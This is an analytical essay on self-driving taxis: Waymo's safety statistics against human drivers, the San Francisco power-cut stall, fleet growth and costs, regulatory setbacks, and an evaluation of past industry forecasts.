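The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars did best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. They did worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of their injury crashes.

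Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must send to the federal safety regulator. It estimates the human crash rate from police reports and traffic figures for all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show an 82% advantage.

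The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although IIHS used a different method.

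The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two measured different kinds of crash over different periods. Waymo also gave extra weight to busy neighbourhoods, which may have raised the human crash rate it used as a benchmark. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could not assess Waymo's competitors because they don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a driver.

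### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from researchers in January, before IIHS published its results. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who also led the work on testing, said Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so it was unfair to compare them with people who also use faster roads. Waymo's benchmark excludes motorways, which partly answers this objection, but it doesn't separate quiet streets from fast main roads.

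Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty. This must lower the injury rate somewhat, because an empty car has no occupants to injure, but it can't explain most of the difference. Pedestrians had 93% fewer injury crashes with Waymo's cars, and airbags inflate whether or not the seats are occupied.

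Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because miles driven by an old version are weak evidence of a new one's safety. Waymo could quickly rebuild its evidence on injuries after a reset. In a single week of four million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have about three at their usual rate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a reset would also wipe out the evidence on deaths, which takes more than a year to collect.

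Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that nobody can interpret the record without knowing how much the remote staff contribute. The figures do measure cars and staff together, which is enough for a passenger who wants to know whether the ride is safe. But forecasting a service without remote assistance requires separating the two contributions.

It is harder to decide which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted people, and professional drivers may be much safer. In July 2026 a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The researchers later retracted this analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber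 and taxi drivers?*). It was based on three Waymo crashes, and City Journal noted that the confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped.

The current version of Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers, which is reasonable, especially for a service that would replace them. Waymo says no public data on such drivers are good enough. The insurance study with Swiss Re, which also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, is a partial substitute. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, so its advantage doesn't come simply from having newer cars.

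### Deaths

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. By a simple calculation that Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, made for Zipper's article, Waymo was worse than human drivers. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one every 64 million, while Americans drive an average of about 80 million miles per death.

Two events are far too few to support this. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 18 million to 520 million miles per fatal crash. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles and City Journal still counted only two fatal crashes, or one every 136 million miles, so the additional miles alone had moved Waymo from worse than average to better.

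The calculation also mixes two ways of counting. The national figure counts a death in a two-car collision once against the miles driven by all cars, including both cars in the collision. Raifman's figure counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone, even if another driver caused it. In one of the two crashes, somebody rear-ended a stationary Waymo and pushed it into other vehicles. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo.

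The method that gives the figure of 275 million miles also works when there have been some deaths. The cars then have to drive until human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of so few deaths over the same distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

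In July 2026 Waymo must have passed 275 million miles, the distance at which a record with no deaths would have been enough proof of safety. With two deaths, it needed more than twice that distance. A third death followed in August, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If that death counts and nobody else dies, Waymo would reach the required distance in about 2028 at its present rate of driving. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which allows for more deaths.

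Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, so it reports them together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that combined category is strong evidence that its cars avoid most violent crashes, but it doesn't show how much they reduce deaths. Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, but two of the three were fatal. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's record on deaths therefore looks close to that of human drivers, though with numbers this small, that could easily be bad luck.

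### The San Francisco power cut

All these calculations treat failures as separate events, so more miles provide more evidence. But Waymo's cars failed together on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco.

The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but they sometimes checked with a remote agent before crossing, and these checks caused the trouble. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced them as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

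According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

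If each of 1,500 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 15 will need it at any moment, and there will almost never be as many as 40. A small staff can handle that. Now suppose all 1,500 need help at once and each request takes half a minute. Seventy agents, the number Waymo later gave for its whole fleet, could answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car would wait almost 11 minutes. By then the first cars would have reached other dark traffic signals and requested help again.

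Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. That distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but the software and the staff were parts of one system, and the cautious software had created the demand that the staff couldn't meet. Waymo has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

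Waymo's crash statistics don't count delayed ambulances, so a fleet can have an excellent record and still be unprepared for an event like a citywide power cut. Driving more miles doesn't help much either, because a thousand cars in San Francisco would meet a thousand times as many cyclists as one car would, but they would all go through the same power cut. For failures with a common cause, the sample size is the number of power cuts, floods or network faults the fleet has been through. A forecaster should expect some of these failures to appear only after a service has become large.

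### Is reliability a bottleneck for other tasks?

After losing his bets, Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than an outsider would guess from test results. But he also concluded that driving may be unusual in needing so much reliability, so people shouldn't expect the same delay everywhere.

Self-driving cars provide good evidence for the first lesson. Karpathy was better informed than most outsiders, yet one faultless ride persuaded him that the technology was close, about six years before the public could hail a driverless car. But the length of the gap between a good demonstration and public use depends on how reliable the technology must be. Going from 90% to 99% reliability adds one nine, so a task that people are happy to hand over at 99% will have a much shorter wait than one that needs 99.9999%.

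Christiano points out that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, but a driver must not fail in the rare hard ones. A software engineer can think for longer, write tests and recheck the work. Karpathy partly disagrees. He thinks software that people rely on has the same problem, because one mistake may open a security hole and expose the personal data of millions. But he makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone lets an AI system write a program without examining the code closely.

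Karpathy is asking how much harm a mistake can do, while Christiano is asking whether anyone can catch it before it does harm. Driving is hard to automate because a mistake can do great harm and there is almost no time to catch it.

| Task | Can a mistake do great harm? | Can someone catch it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Rarely |
| Landing an aircraft | Yes | Rarely |
| Controlling a patient's anaesthesia | Yes | Sometimes, if the monitors give enough warning |
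| Writing software for a bank | Yes | Usually, by testing and review |
| Writing a prototype for one user | No | Usually, when it fails |
| Searching for a mathematical proof | No | Yes, with a proof checker |

Checking a program's work can make up for much of its unreliability. If a program makes a serious error in 10% of its attempts and a review catches 99% of those errors, one attempt in a thousand gets through with an error. The review adds two nines of reliability without any improvement in the program. It adds fewer if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors the program makes, as may happen when one AI system checks another of the same kind.

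Long tasks can also need high reliability even when no single mistake is dangerous. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If it detects and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, that rises to 90%, but a car on the road often has no chance to correct a mistake.

Christiano's second lesson therefore seems right for most office work, but he is less convincing about software that runs a hospital or a power grid, where testing may miss a rare fault. A forecaster can allow for this by asking how many nines of reliability a task needs once checking has caught the errors it can. At Karpathy's rate of about two years per nine, a task that needs 99.9999% reliability would be automated about a decade later than one that needs only 90%, though nobody knows whether reliability improves at the same rate in other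 fields as in driving.

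## From a working car to a widespread service

Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in the Phoenix area in October 2020 and reached its tenth American metropolitan area on 24 February 2026. The cars became more reliable in those years, but to enter a new city a company also needs permits, maps, test drives, vehicles, insurance, enough money to run the rides and some public consent.

### Waymo's growth

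| Date | US metropolitan areas | Driverless rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1 | About 100 | |
| May 2023 | 2 | 10,000 | 6 months |
| August 2024 | 3 | 100,000 | 5 months |
| February 2025 | 3 | 200,000 | 6 months |
| February 2026 | 6, then 10 | Over 400,000 | 12 months |
| November 2026 | 13 to 15 | Over 500,000 | 27 months |

The ride counts up to 2025 come from announcements by Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet. The first is an estimate based on the 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week Waymo was giving in early 2020, of which 5 to 10% were driverless. Some of the rides in 2023 were free. The February 2026 count is from *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Associated Press, 2026), and the latest is from *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The number of areas is also uncertain. In the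 same week of November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15.

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold from May 2023 to August 2024, doubling about every four and a half months. They doubled roughly every six months until early 2025 and have grown much more slowly since. Both figures for 2026 are minimums, so the 27-month doubling time could be too long. But even if Waymo was giving 600,000 rides a week in November, the doubling time would be about 15 months.

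California's regulator publishes more exact counts. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier, a rate that doubles rides in about 20 months, but only 8% more than at the previous peak in April. If the national total was close to half a million rides a week, California supplied about 70% of it, and most of the newer cities were adding few rides.

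In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in Waymo's *Ready to Ride* that the company was "on track" to give more than one million rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo was then giving 400,000 a week, so rides had to double about every eight months, when the last doubling had taken twelve. Extending the previous year's growth would have given a forecast of about 720,000 by December, and even that now looks too high. Waymo was giving half a million rides a week in mid-November and would have had to double that in six weeks, so it will almost certainly miss the target. It would reach a million in about November 2027 if rides doubled every 12 months, and in the summer of 2028 at California's recent growth rate.

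Waymo also planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. By late October it had expanded from six American areas to 15. In its February announcement, however, Waymo mentioned only laying "groundwork for service in 20+ cities", which would be much easier to achieve.

### Other operators

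Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. It had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Baidu's results. That total isn't comparable with Waymo's 15, because it appears to include places such as London where Apollo Go is still testing. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo's cars in California drove about 13 kilometres per ride, including the distance without a passenger. At the same ratio, Apollo Go would have given about 200,000 rides a week, or fewer if much of the driving was testing. It is growing quickly in some places. In Shenzhen, for example, its driverless orders rose about 170% in one quarter.

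Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are much harder to measure, because outsiders can't calculate a growth rate without published driverless mileage. In February 2026, the Associated Press described both as still testing in only a few American cities. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) notes that they were announcing expansions by April.

### Preparing a city

How long a permit takes depends mainly on whether the law already allows driverless taxis. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run the cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In mid-August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, including San Diego. Waymo launched there about two weeks later, on the same day as in Tampa and Denver (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). A forecaster can estimate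 how long an agency will take to decide from how long it took on earlier decisions. Where legislators must first change the law, the forecaster mostly has to predict politics.

Waymo then maps the streets and tests its cars with specialists at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that it was preparing to do this for a German launch. Next, it admits invited passengers in a small area. The Texas services began in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Later growth can be much faster. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reports that in October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week.

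Going from invited passengers to a service for everyone is probably the easiest part to forecast, because Waymo has now done it many times. It took a little over five months in Dallas, almost eight in San Antonio, and at least 31 in Phoenix. A forecaster could reasonably expect it to take between five and eight months in another warm American city. Boston and Detroit, which are on Waymo's list, may take longer because they get more snow than most of the cities so far.

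Simulation can shorten testing, though by less than the distances simulated might lead one to expect. In November 2026 Baidu launched a program that can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) compares this to three years of testing by one car. Apollo Go's real cars already drive almost four times that distance every day. The program's main value is that engineers can choose which situations to simulate.

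### Cars and costs

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. To reach 8,000 on time, the fleet would have to double in ten weeks. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 requires doubling every six months.

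These plans are closely related to the target for rides. In early 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and averaged about 133 rides a week per car, and by the autumn the average was about 125. At that rate, 8,000 cars would give one million rides a week, and 20,000 would give 2.5 million. A forecaster can therefore check a promise about rides against the number of cars, which outsiders can partly follow through factory deals and registrations.

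More cars don't guarantee more rides. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% further in California than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including that the fleet had grown faster than demand and that cars were preparing for new areas. If demand is the problem, Waymo could get all 20,000 cars and still fall well short of 2.5 million rides.

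Money to buy the cars is probably not the main limit. Assuming a price of $150,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost $2.4 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Chinese companies need less capital because they mostly supply the technology and leave partners to own and run the fleets.

The cost of each ride is harder to estimate, but remote staff contribute little to it. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so with 400,000 weekly rides, the average ride takes less than two minutes of an agent's time. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about 60 cents. A human driver who spent 25 minutes on the ride, including the trip to the passenger, would cost more than $8 at the same wage. This comparison leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars, but it weakens Brooks's argument that remote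 staff cancel the savings from removing the driver.

Empty driving probably matters more. For each ride in California in the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 8.2 miles and had a passenger for only 4.25 of them. The extra miles wear out the cars, use electricity and lead to more requests for help. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The count presumably excludes requests that agents answered while the car kept moving.

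Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits or losses separately. The division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it contains other businesses, and Waymo spends heavily on research. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether a typical ride makes money. How quickly an unprofitable service grows depends on how long its investors are willing to fund it, which is difficult to predict even a year ahead.

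Insurance is likely to delay a new company with no record more than it delays Waymo. Insurers set prices from past claims, and after tens of millions of miles they have enough claims to price ordinary crashes. A large parent company can also bear much of the risk itself. A software fault that affects a whole fleet at once is still much harder to price because there are so few examples.

### Public consent and sudden setbacks

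A service can stall for political reasons, as Waymo's did in New York. In August 2025, Waymo received its first permit to test in New York City with a specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in the rest of the state, but withdrew the plan on 19 February 2026. Her spokesperson said that "the support was not there" (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). The city's eight-car test programme expired on 31 March. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's failure to enter the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

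Money and safety data have not been enough to change this. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of 2026, although $12.7 million of it came from an Uber-backed group campaigning mainly on insurance (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). After the Hunter College researchers retracted their critical analysis, their revised report found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The team's leader, Sam Schwartz, accepted that things were perhaps less bad than the first report had suggested, but said there were "still problems" (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

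The setback also hurt Waymo less than the headlines implied. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* notes that Hochul's proposal excluded New York City from the start. Five days after she withdrew it, Waymo launched in four cities in Texas and Florida. The withdrawal would have pushed a forecast for New York much later but hardly changed a forecast of the number of American cities with Waymo service.

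Cruise suffered a far more serious setback. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped its driverless service everywhere. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

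Anyone who had forecast Cruise's growth would have been completely wrong. The total number of driverless rides in the country still rose quickly because a second strong company, Waymo, increased its rides tenfold between May 2023 and August 2024. Waymo probably provides most American driverless rides now, so a similar accident involving one of its cars would reduce the national total much more.

A forecaster can allow for such events without knowing what they will be. Suppose each company has a 15% chance per year of an accident that stops its service for a long time. The chance that a given company avoids this for five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. With three companies whose accidents are independent, the chance that all three are stopped at some point in those years is 0.56³, or about 17%. The 15% is invented, and regulators might restrict every company after one bad crash, but the calculation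 shows why a forecast for an industry can be safer than a forecast for its leader.

California's restrictions on freeway driving are a milder case. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The cars share the same software, so a fault in one state is a reason for caution in all.

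It was Waymo's second such pause of the year. The company had also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in May, after similar incidents, and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It began restoring freeway rides at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, then rose to a record in September. The first pause may have caused much of that dip, though Hubbard's figures can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

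The first pause lasted a little over two months, a natural starting point for estimating the second. But the first set of corrections failed, and the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It has given no date. The second pause will therefore probably be longer, with a fair chance that it lasts well into 2027.

### Why deployment takes so long

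Brooks argues that research, publicity, deployment and economic change happen at different speeds, and that forecasters confuse them. A successful demonstration produces headlines within days, and people then expect the service and its effects on jobs and cities to follow almost as quickly.

The history of self-driving cars largely supports him. Publicity was intense within two years of Google's announcement, but the public service in Phoenix took ten years to arrive. The economic effect is still small. The division that includes Waymo brought in 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

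Brooks is right that deployment needs its own forecast, but the growth table shows that the speed of deployment can change a great deal within a few years. Waymo's weekly rides grew twentyfold between May 2023 and February 2025. Someone who had concluded from the slow years before 2020 that deployment is always slow would have badly underestimated this increase. Growth then slowed because each further doubling required thousands of cars instead of hundreds. A forecaster who extended the trend from the fast years would have believed the target of one million.

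The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators need evidence of safety, much of which comes only from gradual expansion.

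Waymo's practice of opening each city in stages fits this well, and the DMV's freeway order also slowed the company for safety reasons. But safety doesn't explain everything in the table. New York's taxi drivers have livelihoods to protect no matter how safe the cars are, and cars without passengers in California suggest that demand or planning has sometimes been the problem.

AI software can spread much faster than self-driving cars. Google launched its chatbot, now called Gemini, in 2023, and its app had reached one billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer examples like this by arguing that the number of users shows little about how much they use a product. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but by an estimate they cite, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5%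 of working hours. Still, reaching a billion users in under four years is very fast. By comparison, Waymo had given only about 20 million rides in total by February 2026.

Gemini's growth doesn't settle whether physical equipment or safety is the greater obstacle. A chatbot needs neither a new vehicle for each group of users nor proof that it can avoid killing anyone, so we would expect it to spread faster than self-driving taxis under either explanation. A better test would compare services that differ in only one of these requirements.

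Tesla can send its supervised driving feature by download to cars its customers already own, and the feature has spread widely. Its driverless taxis use much the same equipment, but in February 2026 they were still in only a few cities. The main difference is that a supervised car has a person at the wheel who is supposed to catch its mistakes. This suggests that, for driving at least, safety has held back deployment more than the need to build new cars has.

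## How past predictions about self-driving turned out

The dates executives gave for self-driving cars were nearly always too early. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks reprinted a table of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. The dates for eighteen of them had passed by the end of 2025, and he wrote that none had come true, even late. People who made bets or answered surveys did better, as did the sceptics, though the sceptics' predictions were easier to get right.

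### Executives' promises

A list of dates leaves out important differences in wording. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* gives more detail on 26 predictions from 2012 to 2017, 23 of which were due by the end of 2025. The table compares five of them with what happened. It also includes a forecast by Carlos Ghosn, taken from VentureBeat, and one by Lyft's president, taken from Rinehart's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (2024).

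| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | Autonomous cars in cities by 2020, driverless cars "probably" by 2025 | Missed both |
| nuTonomy, 2016 | Driverless taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020 | Missed both |
| Ford, 2016 | A Level 4 car for ride services by 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
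| Richard Holman, General Motors, 2016 | Most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Met in October 2020, if Waymo's Phoenix taxis count |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | Met on the same condition |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler, 2014 | Cars that need no human, perhaps without a steering wheel, could be available by 2025 | Met, if Zoox's small taxi service counts |

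The last three forecasts came true only on a generous reading, and Brooks would presumably not count them as correct because the taxis rely on remote staff. Those forecasts didn't specify who would build the cars or how many there would be. The four clear failures were companies' promises about their own products.

When several companies are trying to launch a driverless service, at least one is more likely to meet a given deadline than any particular company is. If twenty companies each have an independent 5% chance of launching by 2020, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An executive at one of them could therefore reasonably expect a service somewhere by 2020, even though a promise that their own company would launch one would have a 95% chance of being wrong.

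Journalists also made some promises sound bolder than they were. In a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016), Ford announced an "intent" to have a Level 4 vehicle in 2021. Ford's *Looking Further* said the vehicle would operate only within set areas. Yet Autovista24's *BMW sees chance for full autonomy by 2021* listed Ford among the companies aiming for Level 5 by 2020 or 2021.

The same article quotes BMW's head of autonomous driving, Elmar Frickenstein, as saying the company had "the chance" to manage Levels 3, 4 and 5 by 2021. He was most confident about Level 3 and thought the more automated cars might come in small batches. Business Insider's *These 19 companies are racing to put driverless cars on the road* reported without qualification that BMW would introduce a fully self-driving car in 2021. Neither Ford nor BMW met even the more cautious version of its prediction on time.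 In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system.

Some modest forecasts did well. In 2017 Honda expected to sell a Level 3 car by 2020, and it was only about three months late. That year the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first in limited areas, and that proving them reliable might take years. Gizmodo recalled both forecasts in a 2021 article mostly about failed predictions.

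### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promised self-driving cars many times. The forecasts in the table come from Rinehart, Driverless Future and Brooks's 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*.

| When Musk spoke | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tesla will be making self-driving cars | 2016 |
| October 2014 | Owners can sleep until they arrive | 2019–2020, plus 2 to 3 years for approval |
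| September 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas are ready | 2018, plus 1 to 3 years for approval |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | 2019 |
| April 2019 | A million cars need nobody's attention | 2020 |

Most of these dates were one to three years away. If an event has an even chance of happening in any two-year period, an honest forecaster will keep saying "two years" after each missed date. But the chance of six misses in a row, from 2013 to 2025, is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A forecaster who was learning from the misses would have started giving longer estimates well before 2025.

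After Musk's 2019 forecast, Brooks predicted that on the last day of 2020 there would be no Tesla taxis carrying the public without a safety driver. The investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the cars if there were a million of them. Brooks was right, and Musk's forecasts didn't improve much. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla's taxi fleet in Austin, then about 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said it would only double.

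### Urmson's "30 to 50 years"

People often describe Chris Urmson as an optimist who changed his mind. In 2015, when he led Google's self-driving car project, he hoped his son would not need a driving licence, and Business Insider reported this as a 2020 deadline. In 2019 Brooks quoted him as saying driverless cars would slowly join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years".

Urmson's full forecast, which he gave to the laser sensor maker Velodyne Lidar, was that small-scale deployments would come within five years and the technology would then phase in over 30 to 50. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a June 2019 interview in which he put the early deployments at "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles". In August 2024 Waymo was giving 100,000 driverless rides a week. That would take about 800 cars at its later average of about 125 rides per car per week,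 so his five-year forecast was accurate.

Urmson was less careful in another 2019 interview, quoted in a reader's comment under Brooks's essay, where he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Waymo had only about 4,000 in October 2026.

Brooks replied to the reader that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. But the quotation doesn't mention levels, and a technology that phases in over decades could be useful in many cities long before the phase-in ends. Nobody can score that part of the forecast before 2049.

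### Brooks's 2018 predictions

Brooks's list is one of the best-documented sets of sceptical predictions. For most events he gave a year before which they would not happen, marked "NET" for "no earlier than", and for a few he gave a year by which they would happen. These are his main predictions about automated driving, leaving out flying cars, electric cars and the 2032 prediction about taxis with arbitrary pick-up points.

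| Event | Not before | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None by then | Right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Doubtful |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major US city | 2023 | Nuro began delivering pizza in part of Houston in 2021 | Doubtful |
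| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | None known by then | Right |
| A lane where driverless cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | None by then | Right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026 | Right |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | 2027 | No city has plans to | Almost certainly right |
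| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 or 15 cities so far | Very likely right |

The Phoenix case is close. Waymo opened its service twelve weeks before Brooks's date, and it had no fixed stops, so it was less restricted than the one he described. In his defence, the first service area was in the suburbs, not Phoenix itself. He also argues that a service with remote helpers isn't driverless. The Houston case depends on whether pizza delivery counts as package delivery.

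His ten-city prediction was much better. He made it when some executives were promising driverless taxis in ten cities by 2020, and the tenth area opened about 14 months after his earliest date. Strictly, he predicted taxis that people would also drive at other times, and those still don't exist.

In mid-2026 Brooks also declared his fifty-city prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. Waymo has since grown faster than he expected and now needs to grow by a factor of 3.3. It went from five areas to 15 in 2026, and tripling again would bring it to only 45 by the end of 2027.

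### Why "no earlier than" rewards pessimism

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so it still counts as correct if the event happens decades later or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he called his prediction both "solid" and "probably wildly optimistic." Both descriptions were right, because a prediction of this kind can be too optimistic and still be correct.

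Counting how many of Brooks's predictions held can't show whether a date was well chosen or overcautious, since anyone could get a perfect record by predicting that nothing will happen before 2100. Brooks didn't do that, and several of his dates were bold at the time.

A fairer score would also penalise dates that are too early. Suppose "no earlier than" means the forecaster sees a 10% chance of the event happening sooner. The forecaster would then lose 0.1 points for each year the event comes after the date, and 0.9 points for each year it comes before. Moving the date slightly later than the one the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of saving 0.1 points per year moved and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. The expected gain and loss are both 0.09, so forecasters do best on average by giving the date they believe.

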